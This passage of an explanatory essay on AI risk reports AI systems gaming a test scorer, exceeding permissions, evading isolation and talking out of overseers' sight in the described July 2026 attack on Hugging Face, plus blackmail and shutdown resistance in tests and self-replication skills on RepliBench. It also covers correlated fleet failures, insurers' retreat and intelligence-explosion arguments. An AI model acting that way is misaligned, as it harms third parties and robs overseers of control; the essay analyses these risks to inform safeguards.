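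However, good stories might improve a model whatever had made it misbehave, so the improvement does not prove Anthropic's explanation. That explanation is also convenient for a developer, because it moves part of the blame to novelists and bloggers. Elon Musk asked online whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, was to blame, and then added, "Maybe me too." A score of zero on a famous test also calls for some caution, since newer models may have been trained on text about the test. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail scenario greatly reduced blackmail without improving behaviour on a broader assessment.

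Still, the idea is more than an excuse, because changing the text in Tice and colleagues' experiment also changed the behaviour. If the effect also holds for large models, the old fear has helped cause the behaviour people feared. Čapek came surprisingly close to this idea. When Domin reads the robots' manifesto, he asks who taught them such phrases, and the play has already shown Radius in the library.

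People have good reason to keep writing about dangerous machines, since somebody has to describe a risk in order to prevent it. Tice and colleagues got much better results from adding good examples than from removing bad ones, and developers can add good examples without asking anyone to keep quiet.

### How new is the resistance?

Servants who will not stop, and the harm they can do, are an old problem, but machines can now cause that harm in new ways. A jammed switch could keep an earlier machine running, but no earlier machine worked around its switch or behaved worse because of what people had written about machines. Resentment remains the least supported explanation for this resistance, while some experimental evidence supports two others, the habit of finishing a task and the imitation of familiar stories.

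The known safeguards can fail, depending on where the switch is. An instruction to stop has failed in tests, and so has a shutdown procedure that the machine could interfere with. A switch that cuts power to a robot arm through a circuit its software can't reach still works. The size of the risk is unknown because the shutdown and blackmail rates come from artificial tests, but engineers have good reason to put the off switch where the machine can't interfere with it.

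## Many copies of one machine

In the old stories, stopping one artificial being is usually enough, because it is the only one of its kind. Rabbi Loew has a single golem, and Victor Frankenstein could not have made a second creature with the memories of the first. But a trained machine's behaviour depends on a file of weights, which its developer can copy exactly. If a company installs the same file in a thousand robots, they all have the same skills and flaws, and a switch that cuts the power to one does not stop the others.

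*R.U.R.* is an exception among the stories, since its robots come off a production line. In the second act of Čapek's play, the managers think the revolt is over, and Domin announces how he will prevent another. A factory in every country will make "National Robots", each with its own colour and language. The robots will not understand one another, people will encourage the misunderstandings, and every robot will hate those with a different factory mark. Helena calls the plan dreadful. The managers never carry it out, because the robots have already surrounded the house. Dr Gall later calls it a serious mistake to have made the robots' faces so alike, but only because a hundred thousand identical faces are an awful sight.

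Domin wants to set the robots against each other, as empires have done with their subjects. But his plan also contains a sensible engineering idea, that no single cause should be able to affect every machine at once.

### The same average, a different risk

In a correlated failure, many machines fail at once from a shared cause. Suppose a company runs N machines, and each has a probability p of failing on any given day. The correlation ρ measures how strongly two machines tend to fail on the same day. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

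The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the correlation. What changes is the variance, which measures how widely the number varies around that average. Each machine contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Each of the N(N − 1) ways of pairing one machine with another adds ρp(1 − p). Together they give

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the size of a typical departure from the average. The results below are for 1,000 machines that each fail one day in a thousand.

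| Correlation ρ | Expected failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | about 10 |
| 1 | 1 | about 32 |

If failures are uncorrelated, ten or more machines will fail on the same day only about once in nine million days, on average. If the correlation is 1, no machine fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. A crew that can repair five machines a day would almost always be enough in the first case, but in the second it would leave 995 machines broken at the end of the day they failed.

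The formula gives the spread of the failures but not their pattern. A correlation of about 0.1 could come from a shared flaw that stops the whole fleet one day in 10,000, with independent faults causing the other failures. On an ordinary day this company would see about one breakdown, just as it would without the flaw. The chance of the shared failure happening in its first year would be less than 4%. A good average safety record is therefore weak evidence that a fleet has no rare shared fault.

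A correlated failure among copies requires both a shared flaw and something that triggers it in many places at the same time, so identical weights alone do not make the correlation high. If a thousand copies of the arm that learned to reach for the 40 cm mark were each in a different shop, an arm would miss when somebody in its own shop moved the bottle, and those accidents would have little to do with each other. But if head office told every shop to move its bottles on Monday morning, all the arms would miss at once.

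### Driverless taxis in a power cut

San Francisco had such a trigger on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut off electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. According to Fortune (2025), some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that some cars froze with passengers on board.

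Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before going ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already full. Waymo then suspended the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

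Waymo's account does not give the real figures, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog like this can grow. If the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and an outage raises the number coming in from 10 to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front, even though each car may be behaving exactly as its engineers intended.

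Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first put its cars on the road. Many people want a machine to ask a person when it is unsure, but this safeguard was also the weakness the cars shared. The checks had worked in smaller outages, when only a few cars were uncertain, but they failed when the whole fleet became uncertain at the same time.

The company whose cars blocked the roads gave this account, and it blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. That may be true, since police had to direct traffic by hand and human drivers got stuck too. But unlike the human drivers, the cars were all waiting for an answer from the same company.

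Learning seems to have played a minor part. Waymo describes the checks as a procedure that it set up, and a car with entirely hand-written software could have had the same one. The company identified the problem within days and announced an update that gives the whole fleet information about power cuts. Because the cars run copies of the same software, they can all benefit from one car's difficulty, while human drivers mostly have to learn separately, but a bad update would reach every car just as easily.

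In the Reuters report *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, who research automated vehicles, said that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can cope with large-scale failures. Koopman called the outage a warning shot and said that an earthquake would have been a real problem. His point is persuasive because testing a single car, however thoroughly, cannot show a regulator how long a thousand cars would wait for help.

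### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Unlike Waymo's cars, which only got in each other's way, OpenAI's software agents persuaded each other to do things during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The two fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's staff wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

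To test how well its models could exploit security flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were each meant to work alone, without internet access. But many of the tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate by the test's developers that in roughly 30% to 40% of them, the specified flaw cannot be used to retrieve the code.

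On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on an internal system that all the agents could reach. Others found it and replied. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They asked questions, shared discoveries and stolen passwords, and gave each other work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents also developed signals to ask others to wait or to veto a plan, although they still interfered with each other.

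About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The purpose of the attack was to get a passing score. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But from the published description of the test, they concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had found the codes and fail them for cheating. They searched for ways to fool this scorer and looked for information about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the codes were found, so the agents could have submitted them days earlier and passed without the attack.

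METR had other AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers wrote down when they joined. Agents could give more than one reason: 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited the search for solutions, and 21 cited helping other agents or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. None of these reasons resembles the resentment of Čapek's robots. OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up answers, but both accounts describe machines gaming their score.

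Yet some agents put the group before their own task. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the others. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. It thinks this communication grew out of training in which it had taught agents to work together on shared tasks. If so, a useful habit spread to a situation where nobody wanted it, as the habit of giving bad advice did in the experiments on narrow training.

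#### How far the copies acted alike

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This similarity probably made cooperation easier. METR noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack necessary context, and suggests this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

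The agents did not all act alike, however. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never appeared on the board. A few read it and refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Copies with the same weights can behave differently because they have different tasks, have read different messages, and choose their words partly at random.

The agents also influenced each other, which made matters worse than this variety would suggest. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to touch a real company's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Here one machine's failure caused the next, which a correlation between machines that fail separately does not capture.

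Large numbers also made a first discovery likely. Suppose that each agent has only one chance in a thousand of finding a way to contact the others. Among 10,000 independent agents, the probability that none of them finds it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 20,000. Once one agent has left a message where the others can see it, they no longer have to be lucky themselves. A safeguard that stops 999 agents out of a thousand may therefore fail to protect anybody.

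#### What stopped them

OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin shutting down the tests.

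Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. In early July, security staff rebuilt the internal system after heavy use by the agents crashed it, which happened to erase the messages. The managers in charge of the rebuild did not know that the agents had been using a message board, and the agents had a new one within days.

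OpenAI had also left some of its usual safeguards off during the tests. It says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, and that the instructions and software around its public chatbot can make such break-ins over 100 times less likely. The company made these findings after the event, and nobody outside it has confirmed them. If they are accurate, much of the harm happened because safeguards were off, not because they failed. The barrier meant to isolate the agents did fail, because the agents found flaws in it that were unknown to its makers.

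METR's team had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records to read, so it gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The team found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It saw no sign that the model had lied and checked what it could by hand, but could not rule out lying. A model that shares the weaknesses of the models it audits is a less useful auditor than one that does not.

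### Why insurers are backing away

Insurers care whether losses come separately or together. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI system. Their insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is only about $3 million, so an insurer with $30 million can pay every claim in almost any year. But if all the firms depend on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years, and in one year out of a thousand it owes $10 billion, which is a thousand years of premiums at $10 million a year.

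An executive at the insurance broker Aon made the same comparison in AI News' *AI is too risky to insure* (2025). He said insurers can manage a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mishap with an AI agent that causes 10,000 losses at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told Reinsurance News that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools".

Many insurers have responded by trying to leave AI out of their policies. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to do so, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. Insurers can also file to use standard industry clauses, one of which removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text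 or images. A lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that insurers are increasingly applying to use this clause and two related ones.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. It cites a report by The Information that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers with approval can still choose to cover AI, so these figures do not show how many businesses have lost their cover.

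The exclusions are also imperfect evidence that insurers fear correlated failure, because insurers cite individual lawsuits too. One is a solar company's claim against Google for at least $110 million over false statements in AI-written search summaries, a single large loss of a kind insurers have always handled. Chubb's approach is much better evidence of that fear. Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which the failure of one model affects many clients.

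Some people in the industry doubt that the danger is so unusual. Berninger, a security specialist who used to test organisations by breaking into their systems, says in Actuarial Review that language models do not strike a thousand organisations at once. He thinks they make individual attackers faster, and that the extra attacks could add up. The July attack partly supports him, because hundreds of agents concentrated on a few targets rather than thousands.

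The insurers' worst case is also hypothetical. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report, co-written by Kalinich, that presents a scenario of a severe event with direct losses of about $100 billion and states that this is not a forecast. A company's refusal to insure something shows that it cannot price the risk, not that the loss is likely. According to CSIS, the most basic obstacle is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or how they control them. An insurer that does not know whether its 10,000 customers depend on one model or on fifty cannot estimate the correlation.

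Some insurers sell special policies for AI, but CSIS says these pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. It proposes a government scheme for catastrophic losses, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. This would help victims get paid, though it might also give companies less reason to avoid relying on the same model as everybody else.

### Maize, software updates and share prices

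Correlated failures long predate machines that learn, and they can happen without them. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the maize crop in the United States. Most of the country's maize shared an inherited trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but also made the plants vulnerable to the fungus. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

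The closest precedent for the July attack may be the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then quickly recovered most of the loss. In their official report, two US regulators traced the fall to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value depends on share prices. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. Other programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly sold them to each other, which raised the volume and so sped up the first program's selling. Researchers still disagree about how much that program contributed to the fall.

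Rival firms had written these trading programs, so they were not copies of one another. Each might have been harmless alone, but they failed together because each reacted to what the others did. Domin's national robots would not have been safe from this either, since strangers who hate each other can also start a panic. An automatic five-second pause in trading at the Chicago exchange was enough to stop the fall in futures prices, and exchanges have since extended such pauses to individual shares.

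So the objection is largely right. Shared flaws, sudden triggers and chain reactions are familiar, and so are many of the safeguards. Farmers can plant several varieties of a crop, software companies can send an update to a few machines first, and exchanges can halt trading.

### What learning adds

The main new risk is that nobody may be able to find the flaw that the copies share. CrowdStrike identified and withdrew its faulty file within 90 minutes, although technicians then had to repair many computers by hand. Engineers cannot search a learned system's weights for a bad rule in the same way. They can restore an earlier version, but this helps only if the flaw arose later, and a flaw from the original training may be in every version they have.

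Maize is a partial precedent here too. Breeders could not see the weakness by looking at the seed, but they knew which plants had the trait and replaced them within a few seasons. It is harder to know which machines share a learned flaw. Developers of different robots may start from the same ready-made network, even when the products have different names and makers. Even models from separate companies tend to make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

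This limits what Domin's idea can achieve. Suppose a company divides its 1,000 perfectly correlated machines into two groups of 500 with completely different software. The chance that all of them fail on the same day drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the chance that at least 500 fail roughly doubles, to two in a thousand. The change is worthwhile if the city can manage with half its taxis but not with none. If the two kinds of software share half their mistakes, though, the company gets much less protection against losing the whole fleet.

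Trying an update on a few machines first has a similar limit. Testing ten cars on an ordinary day would reveal a steering fault but not Waymo's backlog, which took a large fleet and a widespread power outage to produce. Operators would have to simulate such events, and they can only simulate the ones they think of.

Learning agents can also use ordinary language to tell each other what they find. The trading programs of 2010 affected each other only through prices and orders. OpenAI's agents could explain a discovery, ask for help and persuade a reluctant agent to continue, which no earlier machines had done. Separating the agents properly would prevent this communication, but a company that wants its agents to cooperate on some tasks cannot keep them separate all the time.

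Correlated failure is therefore an old risk that learning makes harder to manage. Pauses, spare capacity and separate systems still work if somebody installs them before the fleet grows. Testing one machine at a time, the usual way to approve a product, does not protect people from what thousands of copies may do together. As far as the published accounts show, neither case killed anybody, but both exposed weaknesses that could do much more harm in an earthquake or a hospital.

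## Machines that build better machines

A copied machine is no better than the original, but people have also feared machines that build better machines, which build better ones in turn, until humans can no longer keep up. This fear is much younger than the golem legend. It appeared in the nineteenth century, soon after Darwin published his theory of evolution, when factory machines were already cutting parts for other machines.

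### Butler's clover

In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press. He traced all machines back to the lever, as biologists trace animals back to simple ancestors, and thought watches might one day make clocks extinct. People keep building useful machines and abandon the rest, which Butler thought had the same effect as natural selection, so that people were creating their own successors. He expected these machines to treat people fairly kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

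Then he called for the destruction of every machine. If people found this impossible, he wrote, it would prove that they were already slaves.

The letter is partly a joke, but Butler kept working on the idea. He recalled in *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the part of the novel he wrote first. The narrator finds a country whose people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years because a scholar convinced them that machines were dangerous. In the chapter *The Machines*, the scholar answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He points out that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and he argues that people play the bee's role for machines. No steam engine builds another, but other machines make each of its parts. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes this as collective reproduction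 by groups of different machines.

The scholar in *The Book of the Machines* is alarmed by "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", not by any existing machine. He argues that people will go on improving machines even if they would all be safer without them, because anyone who refuses better machines falls behind competitors who use them. This argument does not depend on machines having goals of their own. A second scholar in the novel replies that machines are only extra limbs. That was a fair description in 1872 because, as Wiener noted, the machines of Butler's time supplied only power, so people had to do all the designing.

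### Good's last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, imagined a machine that could design a better one. In his short 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, far faster than any before it.

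Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it probably did not. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. The date was wrong, but like other false alarms, that error is weak evidence about whether the mechanism could work.

The better-known version of the argument is in Good (1966), which most writers date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good writes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

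People often repeat the claim without this condition. Yudkowsky leaves it out when he quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, although he has spent much of his career warning that such a machine would be hard to control. His essay treats the explosion as reinvestment, in which a machine uses its intelligence to produce more intelligence. Whether the process takes off then depends on how much each round of investment returns.

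### How the gains add up

In rough outline, engineers at an AI company train a model and use it to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the training method. Some of these changes produce a better model from the same number of computers. The new model is better at AI research, so it helps the engineers find more improvements.

Suppose the first round raises a model's score by g points and each later round yields r times the gain of the one before. If r is below 1, the total approaches

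g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table shows the total gain when the first round adds 10 points.

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 100 | 500 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 11,639 | no limit |

If each gain is half the last (r = 0.5), the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches twice the original improvement. If each gain is 1.1 times the last (r = 1.1), the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and they never stop growing. But it would be hard to tell early on whether r was slightly above or below 1. After five rounds, the totals for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 are about 41 and 61, and measurements of AI ability are rough enough to obscure a difference of that size.

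The formula does not include time. If each round took two years, the 50 rounds in the table would take a century, and people would have plenty of time to react. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The second case is much closer to what people usually mean by an explosion.

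The formula also assumes that r stays the same, but researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore adds to the loop a delay before an improvement helps with research and a measure of how much harder progress becomes as capability rises. If r starts at 1.1 but loses a tenth of its value every round, the second gain is larger than the first, but later gains shrink and the total levels off at about 63 points.

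Progress can also come from outside the loop. AI companies buy more computers every year, so their models would improve even if AI contributed nothing to research. Fast progress alone therefore does not show that r is high.

### AI research by AI in 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a company that sells AI has an interest in reporting a high number. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

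These two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the company would work

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Even in this ideal case, the pace would double only once AI had taken over half the work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the strength of the loop. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems keep speeding up their own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or computers. In a simplified form, their condition is

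return to research × effect of efficiency on ability × effect of ability on research > 1

The first factor measures how much faster training methods improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. For the second factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The score rises by about seven points when a training method becomes three times as efficient. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

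The third factor is the hardest to measure. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold improvement over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points would make research about 1.9 times as productive, well short of three. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

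This is a reasonable reading of poor data. The survey probably exaggerates the benefit, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and a smaller benefit would make the loop even weaker. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold improvement, the current figure would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to rule this out.

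Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with those of its models, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. However, better ideas are useful only if somebody can test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, a model with ten times as many ideas mostly adds to the number waiting to be tested.

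Progress may also be uneven. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half, and further work on the cheap process saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They think a lasting acceleration is more likely in tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work.

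Their model contradicts Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Even a machine that did all AI research by itself might not cause one if each discovery made the next harder. But AI could start a self-sustaining acceleration while people still did some of the work.

### Machines that copy themselves

Some people think machines that can copy themselves would be dangerous even if the copies were no better than the originals. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines called nanobots differ from earlier technologies because they can copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many. He also feared that small groups could use these technologies without the rare materials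 and large facilities needed to build nuclear weapons.

Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. The computer designer Danny Hillis had already told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

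Self-replication is new for robots, but it is one of the oldest dangers, since every infectious disease depends on it. Joy also underestimated the danger from software. He knew that programs could spread through computer networks, but thought that at worst they would disable a machine or a network. In 2017 WannaCry, a self-copying program with no learned behaviour, disrupted hospitals in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

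An AI model trying to spread, whether on its own or on somebody's instructions, would need to do more than WannaCry did. *RepliBench*, a set of 65 tasks that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides the job into parts. The model has to obtain a copy of its weights, find money and computers to run it on, and keep the copy going. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine when only the hardest version of each task was counted. Models were good at renting computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

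By the end of 2025, the Institute was reporting success rates above 60% for two newer models. It still thought a model was unlikely to copy itself successfully in the real world. The tests measured separate abilities in controlled settings, and a real attempt would have to get through every stage. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of five stages has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of passing them all. But if a hundred copies tried independently and nobody noticed, at least one would probably succeed. The results also do not show that any model would try to copy itself without an instruction.

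An escaped copy would be no smarter than the original. To build a better successor, it would need the enormous number of computers that companies use for training, which are hard to rent in secret. So Joy's fear about facilities applies more to copying than to improvement, at least for now.

### Robots need parts

Robots are harder to copy than software. A company can copy a file of model weights in minutes, but a robot needs motors, gears, batteries and chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Samuel Butler's point that each part of a machine has its own "breeders" weakens the fear of self-reproducing robots, because a robot population would have to control most of an industrial economy to reproduce.

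A robot factory run entirely by robots would still depend on its suppliers. If it made 99% of each robot's parts but bought the chips, and its supplier delivered enough chips for 1,000 robots a month, the factory could finish only 1,000 robots a month, even if it doubled its robot workforce repeatedly. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to assemble robots for decades, and their number has not grown explosively. According to the International Federation of Robotics, about 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years.

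The skills of existing robots could improve much faster, since a company can send new weights to a whole fleet overnight. Good foresaw a similar arrangement, in which simple robots would have their "brains" mostly in the main machines. If AI research speeds up, robots may benefit without anyone building more of them. But the arms that reached for missing bottles need better experience of the physical world, and a real arm can't practise a hundred times faster than real time. Simulation helps, though its errors can teach the robot the wrong lesson. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to arrive later in messy tasks like this.

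Economic growth could link the software to the hardware, because better AI earns money that pays for more computers and factories, which lead to better AI and more robots. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but leave it out of their main estimate, partly because it is slower. Robots that could build data centres and chip factories would strengthen the loop considerably, but no existing robots are close to being able to do this.

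### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in their April 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people will shape AI and stay in control of it, and that its effects will take decades to unfold. Electricity and the internet are also normal in this sense, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

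Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Each stage has its own limits. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for several decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes kill people, as in medicine, because users and regulators will ask for proof. An AI company might therefore invent something remarkable in a week, but it could take years to change how hospitals work.

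They also separate intelligence from power, because even a very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows. They recommend familiar engineering safeguards, such as audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs. They would rather make society resilient through many overlapping defences than keep AI in a few hands, which would make everybody depend on those few organisations. Waymo's stalled taxis showed a similar risk in relying on a single source of help.

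Figures from ordinary businesses support them. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected a productivity gain of only 1.4% over the next three.

Critics reply that AI can spread much faster than electric motors did because it is software that runs on computers people already own. Slow adoption also offers the least protection where the improvement loop operates. An AI company doesn't have to persuade hospitals or regulators before it uses a new model in its own research, and if Anthropic's estimate is even roughly right, this change took months. A machine can also do harm without becoming a popular product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so slow adoption by other companies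 offered no protection.

The same attack also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They recommend familiar safeguards such as monitoring, and OpenAI thinks the monitoring it had left off would have caught the agents in time. However, that view depends on companies using such safeguards when they are in a hurry, and Butler's argument about competition is a reason to doubt that they always will.

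The two sides have found some common ground. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research by AI leads to superintelligence within a few years. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but would stop being one if companies soon built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagreed about how likely such systems are in the near future, and the evidence from 2026 does not settle the question.

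### A loss that nobody could undo

Some people fear that an intelligence explosion would permanently take control away from humanity. To apply the outcome test, we have to ask whether this would be a new kind of harm. If the machines killed everybody, it would not be, because a large enough nuclear war or an engineered plague might do the same, and extinction is permanent whatever causes it.

People might also survive but lose control, as in Butler's comparison of humanity to a well-kept horse. Joy quotes a passage on how this could happen without a revolt. People hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until society is too complicated for people to run and turning the machines off would be suicidal. Joy was disturbed to learn that the passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, but thought its reasoning had some merit. Butler's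 scholar believed people already depended on machines this much, since without them they would die out in six weeks.

People can depend on machines and still control them. A modern city could not survive for long without electricity, but voters and regulators still decide how to produce it and what to charge. People lose control only if they can no longer change what the machines do, or can no longer recognize when a change is needed.

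Conquered peoples have lost control of their own future, sometimes permanently, but a lasting loss of control by all of humanity would have no real precedent. Human rulers die, quarrel and need soldiers and workers who may refuse to obey. Machines that could maintain and replace themselves would not depend on people in this way. Losing control to such machines has a better claim to be new in kind than any other harm people attribute to artificial beings. It is also the most speculative of these harms, because today's machines still need people to build chips, generate power and repair equipment.

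Whether or not the harm is new, its permanence creates a problem for safety engineers, who normally learn from accidents. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied one crash after another, but nobody could study an irreversible loss of control and do better next time. Even a small risk of 0.2% each year adds up to about 18% over a century.

Governments face the same difficulty with nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and some of their methods could be useful here. They track the rare materials needed for bombs and require special containment for dangerous pathogens. They could also track the large stocks of advanced chips needed to train the most capable models, which are hard to hide. These methods are weaker against a finished model, because someone can steal it as a file. Unlike a warhead, a model might also help design a more capable successor.

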